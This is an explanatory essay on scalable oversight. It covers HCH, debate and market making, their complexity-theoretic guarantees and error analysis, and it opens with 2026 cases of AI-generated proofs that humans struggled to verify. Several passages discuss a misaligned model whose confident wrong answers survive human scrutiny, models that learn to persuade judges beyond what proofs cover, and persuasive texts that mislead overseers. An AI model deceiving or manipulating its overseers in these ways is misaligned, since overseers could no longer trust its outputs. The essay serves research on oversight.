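# Idealized oversight procedures: what unbounded schemes for checking superhuman work prove, and what they leave open

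## The problem of checking work that no single person can check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give AI systems correct feedback on outputs that a human cannot check directly. Several of its best-known proposals start from an ideal evaluation procedure, defined without regard to the resources it needs, that would give the right verdict if run in full. In one, a person consults endless copies of themselves. In another, two perfect debaters argue before a human judge. A third uses a market to predict what a person would conclude after hearing every argument. Nobody could run these procedures, but they are meant to show that limited human judgment could in principle evaluate work far beyond any one person's abilities. Researchers disagree about how useful such a demonstration is to people who train real systems.

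Mathematics provided a large, public example of this difficulty in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI published results from an internal model that the public could not use, in a post titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). For some of them OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate. The rest depend on human readers. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

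Human readers have struggled to check the proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean verification, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones; he worries about the part without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Dongryul Kim, another number theorist, found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work. But he told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, as relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

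When a proof has a Lean certificate, the computer has confirmed that each step follows from the last, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. Leech and his co-authors noted that, as of 10 October, nobody had done this for the new batch. There is some reason to worry about mismatches. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to its Lean proof, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does capture a solution.

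### Why human approval is a weak training signal

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. This works as long as people give better outputs higher ratings.

Suppose graders approve a correct proof with probability *a*, which is below 1 because they reject some correct proofs they cannot follow. Suppose also that they catch the flaw in a polished but wrong proof with probability *q*, and approve the proof otherwise. Training on approval then favours the wrong proof whenever 1 − *q* > *a*. If *a* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, for example, graders approve the wrong proof 90% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time. Hiring more graders of the same kind does not help, because more ratings would only give more precise estimates of these two percentages.

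The numbers are invented, but a low *a* is easy to believe. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the October manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, though his criticism was of the prose and didn't bear on whether the theorems were correct. As for a low *q*, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives the example of a misaligned system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

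In mathematics, a developer can avoid some of this by rewarding Lean proofs instead of approval, but most work has no equivalent of Lean. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions research advice as a task with no uniquely verifiable correct solution, and much of engineering, policy and law looks similar. Even mathematical arguments in ordinary prose need people to check them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish for those problems without expert review.

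### Four claims

A developer who wants a better signal than approval can first ask which evaluation they would trust if cost were no object, and then look for something affordable that gives the same result. The strategy rests on four claims, and each could be true while the next is false:

1. A procedure M, with access to a human H, would give the right verdict if someone ran it in full.
2. M is too expensive to run.
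3. A cheaper protocol reaches the same verdict as M.
4. Training produces models that follow that protocol.

The letters come from work by UK AISI on making debate robust to human mistakes. H is a human oracle: the human judge, modelled as a black box that answers short questions and that nobody can inspect or re-code. Formally,

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. The output is a distribution because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. M is the plan that fixes which questions go to H and how the answers combine, and M(H) is the plan carried out with that particular human. M is typically a recursive tree: a large question splits into smaller ones, those split again, and H answers the leaf questions at the ends of the branches, which are small enough for one human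 to answer directly.

In this notation, UK AISI state the first claim as "M(H) is safe". For this to hold, M must withstand whatever mistakes H makes, because M has access to H only through questions and answers. M can reduce random errors by repeating a question. If a person answers correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, the majority answer over five attempts is right about 99% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct systematic errors, which people make every time, so M can avoid them only by asking H different questions.

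It is usually easy to show that M requires too much work. A tree that splits every question into ten, ten levels deep, ends in 10¹⁰ leaf questions. At one minute per question, one person working nonstop would need about 19,000 years to answer them.

The less demanding protocol is usually a set of rules for an exchange between AI systems and a human, in which the human answers only a few of the questions that M would require. Proofs that such a protocol matches M generally assume optimal play, meaning that the AI systems find and use the best possible strategy under the rules. But training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the training cases, and a model might learn to persuade the human judge in a way that the proof doesn't cover.

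A proof that some M gives the right verdict under stated assumptions about H therefore addresses only the first claim. The constructions differ in how much they contribute to the third. A person consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, is an M, but any shortcut has to come from elsewhere. Debate has a built-in shortcut because an actual debate follows only one path through all the arguments the two sides could have made. Market making tries to replace the long sequence of arguments with a forecast of the view the human would finally reach after hearing them.

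### Solving and checking

Computational complexity theory gives a reason to take seriously the idea that a short exchange could match the verdict of a procedure that takes thousands of years. The theory deals with problems that are yes-or-no questions about an input of some size *n*. It groups them into complexity classes by how fast the resources a computer needs to solve them grow as *n* does.

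P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For example, deciding whether *n* numbers add up to more than a million takes *n* − 1 additions and one comparison, so that problem is in P.

The question could instead be whether some selection from these numbers adds up to exactly a million. A list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, roughly 10³⁰, which is too many to try. But if somebody names a selection that works, anyone can confirm it with at most 99 additions. NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate, such as the selection above, that a computer can check in polynomially many steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP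 can't be solved in polynomially many steps, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is that the time needed to solve one standard problem in NP grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026. If the disproof is correct, some of these searches can be done faster than people had assumed. It would not show that they can be done in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP could still be true.

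Formal proof has the same structure as the selection problem. "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most *n* lines?" is in NP, with the proof itself as the certificate. Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's Claude model, and that the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified it within about a day. They could certify it without following the argument. The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

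This is about the simplest way for the third claim to be true. M is a search through every possible proof up to some length. In the easier protocol, a powerful system produces a certificate and a checker verifies it. The checker need not trust the system or match its ability. But certificates in NP only cover the answer yes. If the system reports that *no* selection from the list adds up to a million, nobody knows of a short document that would, in general, confirm it.

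Many questions also have no short certificate for yes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game on an *n*-by-*n* board that ends after at most *n*² moves. The answer is yes if the first player has a move such that, whatever the reply, there is a further move such that, whatever the reply, and so on until the first player wins. A written winning plan must list an answer to every possible sequence of replies, and that list grows exponentially with the length of the game. A computer can still settle the question in a modest amount of memory by working through one line of play at a time and reusing the space. The question is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory, however long the computation takes. Debate looks promising to theorists as a way past the limits of certificates because PSPACE problems have this back-and-forth of move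 and reply.

Beyond it come three larger classes. EXP allows a number of steps that grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ or 2 to the power of a polynomial. It includes PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many states it can be in, and once it repeats one it will loop forever. NEXP is the exponential version of NP: a yes has a certificate, but the certificate may be exponentially long, and so may the time to check it. No judge could read such a thing from end to end. R drops the limits altogether and contains every problem that some computer program answers correctly in finite time. Some problems lie outside even R, the standard example being whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. In order,

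P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R.

The symbol ⊆ means that each class is contained in the next and may be equal to it. P is provably smaller than EXP, so at least one of the first three inclusions must be strict, but determining which is a famously hard problem.

Theorists use complexity classes to measure how much an oversight procedure can check. They model the human as a judge who can do only polynomial work, add powerful AI systems that the judge has no reason to trust, and ask how large a class of problems the judge can then settle correctly. The larger the class, the harder the work that the judge could evaluate, given optimal play. The measure is rough because "polynomial" describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and *n*³ steps may already be far more than a person can manage on a long document.

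### A sum that nobody can do alone

To make the constructions easier to compare, suppose an AI system reports that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 518,304. Each person available to check this can either look up the number at a single position in the list or add two numbers that somebody hands them. Nobody can read the whole list or keep a running total.

A computer can solve the problem easily, with 1,023 additions and a comparison. The problem is hard only because of the limits on the people. This makes the example useful, because a reader can see what the right verdict would be even though no person in the example can reach it. H answers two kinds of leaf question, lookups such as "What is the number at position 417?" and additions such as "What is 212 + 95?" M would have to be a plan for turning answers like these into a verdict on the total.

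A single grader's approval is no evidence that the total is right. A grader who looks up position 417 learns one number, which gives them no reason to prefer 518,304 to 518,305. Spot checks hardly help, since a hundred look-ups leave 924 numbers unseen, and a mistake in any one of them, or in any one addition, is enough to make the total wrong. The ideal procedure therefore has to organize as many of these limited people as it takes to reach the right total together. The protocol that uses less human work has the harder task of exposing a false total with only a handful of human look-ups and additions, though it can also question the system that reported the total and reward a rival system for finding the mistake.

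## Humans consulting copies of themselves

Nobody in the example can total the 1,024 numbers alone, but a large enough group can if its members divide the work sensibly. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) describes a way to organize such a group for any question, using copies of a single person as its members. He first posted the idea in January 2016. The name HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH" and, like the procedure, contains itself.

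### From a definition to a tree

In Christiano's example, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. It answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he were asked it and had the machine to consult. The imitated Hugh can therefore ask questions too, which another imitation of Hugh answers, and so on without end.

In symbols, let h(q, F) be the answer that Hugh gives to a question q when he can consult a machine F. HCH is a machine F that satisfies

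F(q) = h(q, F) for every question q.

Strictly, F(q) is a probability distribution over answers, like the output of the human oracle H.

The questions form a tree. For the list of numbers, the Hugh at the top receives the question "What do positions 1 to 1,024 add up to?" He asks one copy about positions 1 to 512 and another about positions 513 to 1,024, then adds their replies. Each copy does the same with half of its own range. After ten rounds of halving, each question covers one position, and the copy who receives it looks up the number. This takes 1,024 look-ups at the bottom and 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 additions above them. At a minute each, that is about 34 hours of human work. But if all the copies work in parallel, the answer takes 11 minutes, one for the look-ups and ten for the rounds of addition. The Hugh at the top then only has to compare this answer with the reported total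 of 518,304.

The same pattern could apply to less mechanical work. Vaniver, a commenter under Christiano's post, imagined Hugh trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it, but he sees that three lemmas would be enough, so he gives one to each of three copies. The copy working on the first lemma may find that it needs three more, and eventually some copy receives a lemma it can prove outright. Because the copies don't know what is happening elsewhere in the tree, they might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

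In HCH, Hugh decides how to split each question, whereas a plan M fixes the splits in advance. This is easy in the addition example, where he only has to know how to halve a range. For a conjecture, he has to guess which lemmas would help, and a poor guess wastes all the work his copies do on those lemmas.

The definition also leaves open how long each copy may think. Rafael Harth, another commenter, treated HCH as a family of schemes that differ in who the person is and how much time each copy gets. He noted that time has to stop for each copy while it waits for replies. Ought, a research organization that studied how to break thinking into small tasks, gives each worker 15 minutes in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. With real workers, Ought suggests, one person could work on a question until the first sub-question comes up, then leave notes for a second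 person, who would take over once the reply arrives.

People often want an AI system to act on what its users would think if they had considered everything properly. Christiano regards HCH as the best available way to state this precisely, and calls the result a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also says the idea has plenty of problems. The definition is precise because, apart from mathematics, it relies only on how one person behaves when given a question, some replies and limited time, so it doesn't require a definition of wisdom. Whether the tree's answers are wise depends partly on whether hard thinking can be split up this way.

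Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that the best Hugh could hope for is the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. He may be right, but speed matters a lot when the unaided work would take 19,000 years. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's views that he has endorsed as reasonable, goes further, arguing that if a tree can do the work of one person thinking for a very long time, it can also do the work of a team, then a team of teams, and eventually an economy the size of the United States.

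### Weak and strong HCH

Christiano later extended the construction, and researchers now distinguish two forms. In weak HCH, copies exchange only short messages, and each copy is finished once it has replied. In strong HCH, copies can also hold longer exchanges and pass pointers, which are short references to objects too large to read. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* warns that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak form, while Christiano uses it to mean the strong one.

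The addition tree needs only weak HCH if every copy can look up positions in the list. Each question fits on one line, and each reply is a number. Sorting a million numbers is harder because, as Ought points out, the list is too long to hand to anyone. The sorted list would also be too long to hand back.

Pointers solve both problems. Suppose Hugh receives the request "Sort list #1", where #1 is a pointer. He can open the list a little at a time, or pass the pointer on without looking at the list. He asks two copies of himself to sort half the list each, and they return pointers to two sorted lists. To merge them, a copy opens only the first number of each, takes the smaller, and gives pointers to the remaining numbers to the next copy, who does the same. The final reply is a pointer to the complete sorted list, although no copy has looked at more than two numbers at a time.

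A pointer can also refer to another copy in its current state of mind, so Hugh can continue a conversation with it. Suppose he asks a copy to review the studies on a drug, and its reply mentions conflicting results. In strong HCH, he can ask that same copy which study was the largest. In weak HCH, he would have to ask a new copy that has read none of the studies, and fit whatever he wanted it to know into his question.

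Ought notes that copies with pointers can carry out any computation. Each copy can perform one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by reading one symbol, writing another and pointing the next copy to the right place. Accordingly, the proofs listed in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* show that the weak form reaches the class EXP and the strong form reaches R.

### Versions that somebody could build

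Since nobody can run an infinite tree, Christiano also defined three versions that put an existing kind of system in its place:

- For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- For a reinforcement learner A, an algorithm that adjusts its outputs to earn higher scores, max-HCHᴬ is the output A produces when it tries to maximize the score from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
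- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

Christiano stresses that HCHᴾ is entirely different from P's prediction of HCH, though the two are easy to confuse. To predict HCH, P would have to forecast the outcome of the whole infinite tree, which nobody could ever observe to correct the forecast. HCHᴾ concerns one human at a time, so a developer can let a real person ask P sub-questions, record the person's answer, and train P on the record.

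The drawback is that P's own mistakes become part of what it has to predict. If P gives a wrong subtotal for positions 1 to 512, a person who relies on it will report a wrong total for the whole list, and P must give that same wrong total to predict the person's answer correctly. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than a direct forecast of HCH, and inherited mistakes are one way this could happen.

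Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of Christiano's text, compares max-HCHᴬ with a learner that maximizes the score HCH would give. The second seems much more likely to act well, but developers can't train it by conventional methods because nobody can supply HCH's scores. A real person can supply the scores for max-HCHᴬ with the learner's help. Suppose A reports the total as 518,304. The person asks A for the total of each half of the list, gets 260,000 and 258,304, and confirms that these add up. The person's approval is then only as reliable as the two subtotals, which also came from A.

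By definition, none of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it uses. Christiano didn't know whether they could match it. His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could and the other two probably couldn't. One reason to share this intuition is that max-HCHᴬ doesn't have to answer as a human would. It can submit a proof that no person would have thought of, as long as a person with help rates it highly. HCHᴾ might lose some of its predictor's abilities. For example, if the predictor has learned to recognize a disease from scans by patterns that nobody can put into words, that skill is of little use for predicting what a person would say about the scan.

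HCHᴾ is also the limit of a sequence of training stages. In Harth's description, P first learns to predict an unaided person, and each later version builds on the one before. No developer can fully reach this limit, because that would take infinitely many stages, each with its own training. Stopping after a few stages gives a practical training method called amplification and distillation.

### Mistakes in a large tree

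Even the ideal tree consists of people who make mistakes. Suppose the look-ups are flawless and each addition fails independently with probability 0.001. The chance that all 1,023 additions succeed is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

People who are right 99.9% of the time would get the total wrong in almost two runs out of three, ignoring the rare case in which two mistakes cancel out. If the look-ups fail at the same rate, the chance of a run without mistakes falls to 13%. For a tree with N steps and an error rate of *p* per step, that chance is roughly e^(−*pN*), so mistakes become likely once N approaches 1/*p*.

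Ought observes that a mistake by the person at the top always makes the final answer wrong, while a mistake further down does so only if the people who use that reply aren't careful enough to notice it. In the addition tree, care wouldn't help much, because a subtotal of 260,010 looks as plausible as 260,000 and nobody higher up has seen the numbers it came from.

A majority vote again takes care of random errors. If three copies perform each addition on the same two numbers, the majority can be wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens with probability

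3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003.

The chance that all 1,023 majorities are right is then about 99.7%, but this takes three times as many additions. Larger trees need more votes per question, though the number grows slowly. With 10¹⁰ leaf questions and the same error rate, three votes per question would leave about 30,000 wrong majorities, while nine would reduce the chance of any wrong majority to roughly 0.1%.

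The placement of the votes matters. Suppose the reported total is correct, and three complete trees vote on whether to accept it. Each tree accepts with probability 0.36, so at least two accept only 29% of the time, less often than a single tree would. Having each copy ask both of its sub-questions three times would also be a mistake, because every copy that received one would start a complete tree of its own. With six questions per copy instead of two, the bottom level would contain 6¹⁰ look-ups, about 60 million. Repeating only the addition avoids this growth.

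All of these figures hold only if errors are independent, which is a generous assumption when every voter is a copy of the same person. Suppose Hugh has a habit that makes him add one pair of numbers wrongly 60% of the time, always getting the same wrong answer. A majority of three copies is then wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

M could get around such a habit by totaling the odd-numbered positions first and then the even-numbered ones, so that the copies add different pairs of numbers. If the new total differs from the earlier one, at least one of them is wrong. But if the number at position 417 contains a smudged 7 that Hugh reads as a 1, both totals will include the same misreading and will agree.

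Voting is also harder on questions outside arithmetic, because they can have more than one correct answer. Five copies looking for the best objection to a policy might find five different good ones, and a sixth copy's subtly misleading answer wouldn't stand out as the minority view. The copies would then need to discuss their answers and settle on one, and a persuasive but mistaken copy could win over the others.

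### Recursions with more than one solution

The definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that questions shrink until somebody can answer them without help, as they do in the addition tree. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply, a case Vaniver described as an infinite tower that never does any work. Then h(q, F) = F(q), and the equation that defines HCH becomes F(q) = F(q). Every machine satisfies this equation, so the definition doesn't determine any answer.

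A commenter called cousin_it raised a more troubling possibility under Christiano's post. A text might be so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it as their own answer. If Hugh consults the machine before answering any question, a machine that always returns this text satisfies the definition, because Hugh reads the text and repeats it, as the machine predicted. A machine that gives sensible answers may satisfy the definition too. Each such solution is called a fixed point, meaning that the process returns it unchanged. In an infinite tree, nobody needs to have written the persuasive text, since every copy receives it from a copy further down.

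Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions if the questions are not well-founded, meaning that a chain of questions can continue forever. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself. The same concern applies to versions that developers could build, because a training process that ends with a predictor that agrees with its own predictions has found a fixed point, but it may not be the sensible one.

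Kennaway suggested that Hugh should only ask questions that are "smaller" than the one he received. If every chain of ever smaller questions must end, there is exactly one solution. Hugh answers the smallest questions without the machine, so his own behavior fixes those answers. The answers to questions of the next size depend only on answers that are already fixed, so they are fixed too, and so on for every larger size. In the addition tree, the size of a question is the number of positions it covers, which falls from 1,024 to 512 and finally to 1. The persuasive text can't be a solution there, because a copy that looks up a single position never consults another copy.

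This remedy relies on Hugh to choose smaller questions. A limit on depth does the same thing automatically. Each question comes with a number that falls by one at every level, and a copy that receives a zero must answer alone. Ought uses a more flexible rule, which sets a budget for the total number of calls. A person who asks a sub-question decides how much of the remaining budget it may use and gets back whatever is left. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded.

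Another approach allows loops but limits other resources. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. If every program in such a chain has a bounded running time and can ask only questions of bounded length, there are finitely many possible questions, and a consistent set of answers exists. Some of these answers may have to be random. If Hugh always says the opposite of the machine's answer, neither yes nor no is consistent, but answering yes at random half the time is. Proving that a consistent set of answers exists doesn't show that it is the only one, so this approach leaves cousin_it's problem open.

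Limiting the depth solves that problem but reduces what the procedure can do. With nine rounds of halving instead of ten, each copy at the bottom of the addition tree would have two positions to look up, which is more than it can manage, so the procedure would fail. For harder work, nobody knows how many levels are enough. When cousin_it asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions, Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but no individual in it has more than a day. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

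### How guarded the human should be

A depth limit rules out bad answers that no one wrote. It doesn't help if one copy accidentally writes a persuasive and harmful text, because the copies above it may pass the text upward. Hugh has to guard against this through the way he treats the replies he receives.

Christiano thought that a more guarded human would make the system more likely to reflect that person's interests but less capable. He left open whether a sufficiently prudent person could have a system that was both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

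In the addition tree, Hugh can protect himself by ignoring every reply that isn't a number. This blocks the persuasive text and loses nothing useful, since all the useful replies are numbers. But suppose the question is which of two research programs deserves funding. Then the useful replies are arguments, and some of the best ones would change Hugh's mind about what matters. If he refuses to let any reply do that, he is safe from manipulation, but he will give much the same answer as he would have without the copies.

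## Unbounded debate and the proof that a weak judge suffices

A tree of copies can total the 1,024 numbers, but people have to carry out 2,047 steps, whereas debate settles the same question in eleven. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't check directly. They also proved that a judge with very limited powers can decide an enormous range of questions if the debaters play perfectly.

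In a debate, two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. Nobody assigns the debaters sides, so both can give the same answer and neither has to defend something false. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards a system can answer questions directly.

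Irving and his co-authors give the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was still a good enough reply to Alaska, so she has to open with the best destination to win.

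This debate never gets to Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Those arguments are part of the debate tree, which contains every course the debate could have taken. An actual debate follows only one path through the tree. One path can be enough if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They consider it an empirical question whether this holds for human judges, but it can be proved for the list of numbers.

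### Ten additions and one look-up

Suppose the correct total is 518,294, so the reported 518,304 is ten too high. Alice defends the reported total and Bob disputes it. Alice first states a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge adds the two subtotals, and Alice loses at once if they don't make 518,304. Bob then picks a half to attack, Alice states a subtotal for each of the two quarters in it, and so on. After ten rounds a single position remains. The judge looks up the number there, and Alice wins if it matches her claim.

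Alice can't win this debate if Bob plays well. Say the true subtotals are 260,000 and 258,294. If she states both correctly, they add up to 518,294 and the judge catches her, so she has to misstate at least one. She could put the whole excess in the second half, divide it between the two, or overstate one half by fifteen and understate the other by five. Bob then picks a half with a false subtotal. Alice is now defending a false total for a shorter list, so the same reasoning applies. By the end she is defending a false claim about one number, perhaps that position 700 holds 212 when it holds 202.

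If the reported total is correct, Alice can state correct subtotals in every round, and Bob has no winning reply. So with perfect play, the verdict is right whether or not the reported total is correct. At a minute per step, the debate takes 11 minutes, the same as the tree of copies, but it needs one person instead of over a thousand.

The shorter procedure also makes a random mistake less likely. If each step fails with probability 0.001, the judge completes all eleven steps correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 13% for the full tree. Systematic mistakes are still a problem, because if the judge always misreads the smudged 7 at position 417, Bob can steer the debate to that position and defeat a correct total.

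Alice must state both subtotals before Bob picks a half. If he had to pick first, she could state that half correctly and put the whole error in the other one. The 1,023 positions that the judge never looks up still affect the result, because Alice has to make claims about them while Bob can still attack any of them.

Bob also has to know which half is false. If the whole error is in one position and he picks halves at random, he reaches it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In this example he can find the error by doing the additions himself. In harder cases, neither debater may be able to find it. This weakness is known as the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it as a significant vulnerability of debates that split claims in this way.

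The halving that works on 1,024 numbers also works on lists too long for any computer to go through. Irving and colleagues use it to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. The best algorithm they cite takes roughly 2 to the power of *n*/2 steps, or about 10³⁰ for *n* = 200. In a debate, Alice claims a count for the whole range and for each half, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left after 200 rounds. The judge does 200 additions and checks whether that number is prime, which a computer can do in polynomial time.

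### Why debate reaches all of PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge exists for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer.

The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements about variables that can each be true or false, with "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each variable. Alice claims the formula is true, and Bob denies it. They take the variables from left to right, with Alice picking a value for each "there exists" variable and Bob for each "for all" variable. The judge then inserts the values and works out whether the result is true.

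Two small examples show how this works:

- ∃x ∀y (x or y)
- ∃x ∀y (exactly one of x and y is true)

With two variables there are only four possible debates:

| x (Alice) | y (Bob) | x or y | exactly one of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false |

In the first formula, Alice sets x to true and wins whatever Bob does, so the formula is true. In the second, Bob wins by copying whichever value Alice picks, so the formula is false. If the second formula began with ∀y ∃x instead, Alice would move after Bob and could always pick the opposite value, so it would be true.

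The same holds for any number of variables, because "there exists an x such that for all y" means Alice has a move that works against every reply. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible debates, but the judge only has to plug 300 values into the formula.

It remains to show that every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game like this. Irving and colleagues take this from a textbook theorem. The halving trick explains why it is true:

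1. Take a program that solves the problem with *p* bits of memory, where *p* is polynomial in the size of the input and includes the program's record of where it is in its own instructions. The memory has at most 2ᵖ possible states, so a program that stops must do so within 2ᵖ steps.
2. Alice claims that the program answers yes. She writes down the final state, which contains that answer, and the state after half of the 2ᵖ steps. If the program stops early, its state simply stays the same from then on.
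3. Bob picks the first or the second half of the run. Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and they continue for *p* rounds.
4. The disagreement is now about a single step of the program, which the judge checks.

If the program answers yes, Alice can win by writing down the true middle state each time. If it doesn't, at least one half of her claimed run is false, because two correct halves would join into a correct run. Bob picks a false half in each round, until Alice has to defend a step that the program would not take. The judge reads about *p* states of *p* bits each, which is a polynomial amount. In logical notation, the debate is ∃m₁ ∀h₁ ∃m₂ ∀h₂ and so on, where each m is Alice's middle state and each h is Bob's choice of a half.

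With *p* = 300, the program could run for up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) steps, but the debate would take only 300 rounds.

Shorter debates reach smaller complexity classes. With no statements, the judge has to solve the problem alone, which gives P. If Alice makes one statement, it can serve as a certificate, which gives NP. Each further statement moves the debate up one level in a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, and debates of polynomial length reach PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare the first case to supervised learning, where people supply the answers, and the second to reinforcement learning, where people only have to recognize a good answer.

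Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the link between debate and complexity theory as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their proof also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest debater and explains why a second debater is useful. By a theorem from 1992, a single untrusted system can prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge, but the theorem fails when the judge's work includes questions to a black box such as a human.

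### How little the judge has to read

The judge can still do less work than ten additions and a look-up. Alice could write out the entire tree at once, with all 1,024 numbers and 1,023 subtotals. Bob then points to an entry that either isn't the sum of the two entries below it or doesn't match the list. The judge reads the 11 bits that identify the entry, then does one addition or one look-up.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Debate is efficient with your time* to work out how many bits a judge has to read in general. They model a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* bits for the position of the disputed gate, plus 3 bits for its claimed output and its two inputs.

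The same trick works for longer debates when applied to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step that is wrong. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge then needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Increasing the input from a thousand bits to a million roughly doubles the amount to read. If the answer depends on every one of *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits in any debate.

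These results are stated in bits, so we can infer little from them about how long a human judge would take. In the addition example the disputed step is a small sum, but in a legal or scientific argument it might be a sentence that takes an afternoon to understand.

### The role of optimal play

A judge who does one addition relies on Bob for everything else. Suppose Alice defends the false total of 518,304 and puts the whole error in the second half, but Bob attacks the first half. Alice can state correct subtotals from then on, and the judge will see ten correct additions and a matching number. A debate about a correct total would look the same. The judge can conclude that the total is right only by assuming Bob would have attacked a false half if one existed.

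A judge who did not assume optimal play could be certain of the answer only if the record of the debate proved it. The record would then be a certificate of the kind that defines NP, so debate would fall from PSPACE to NP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes this point about several oversight schemes. When a scheme accesses a complexity class, the human has a strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly, but the human may still be unable to verify those answers.

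Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can tell who won a game of Go by checking the rules and counting the score. If both players were perfect, the result would also show whether the first player can force a win from the opening position. If the loser played badly, the result would show very little about that, and the novice might not be able to recognize the bad play.

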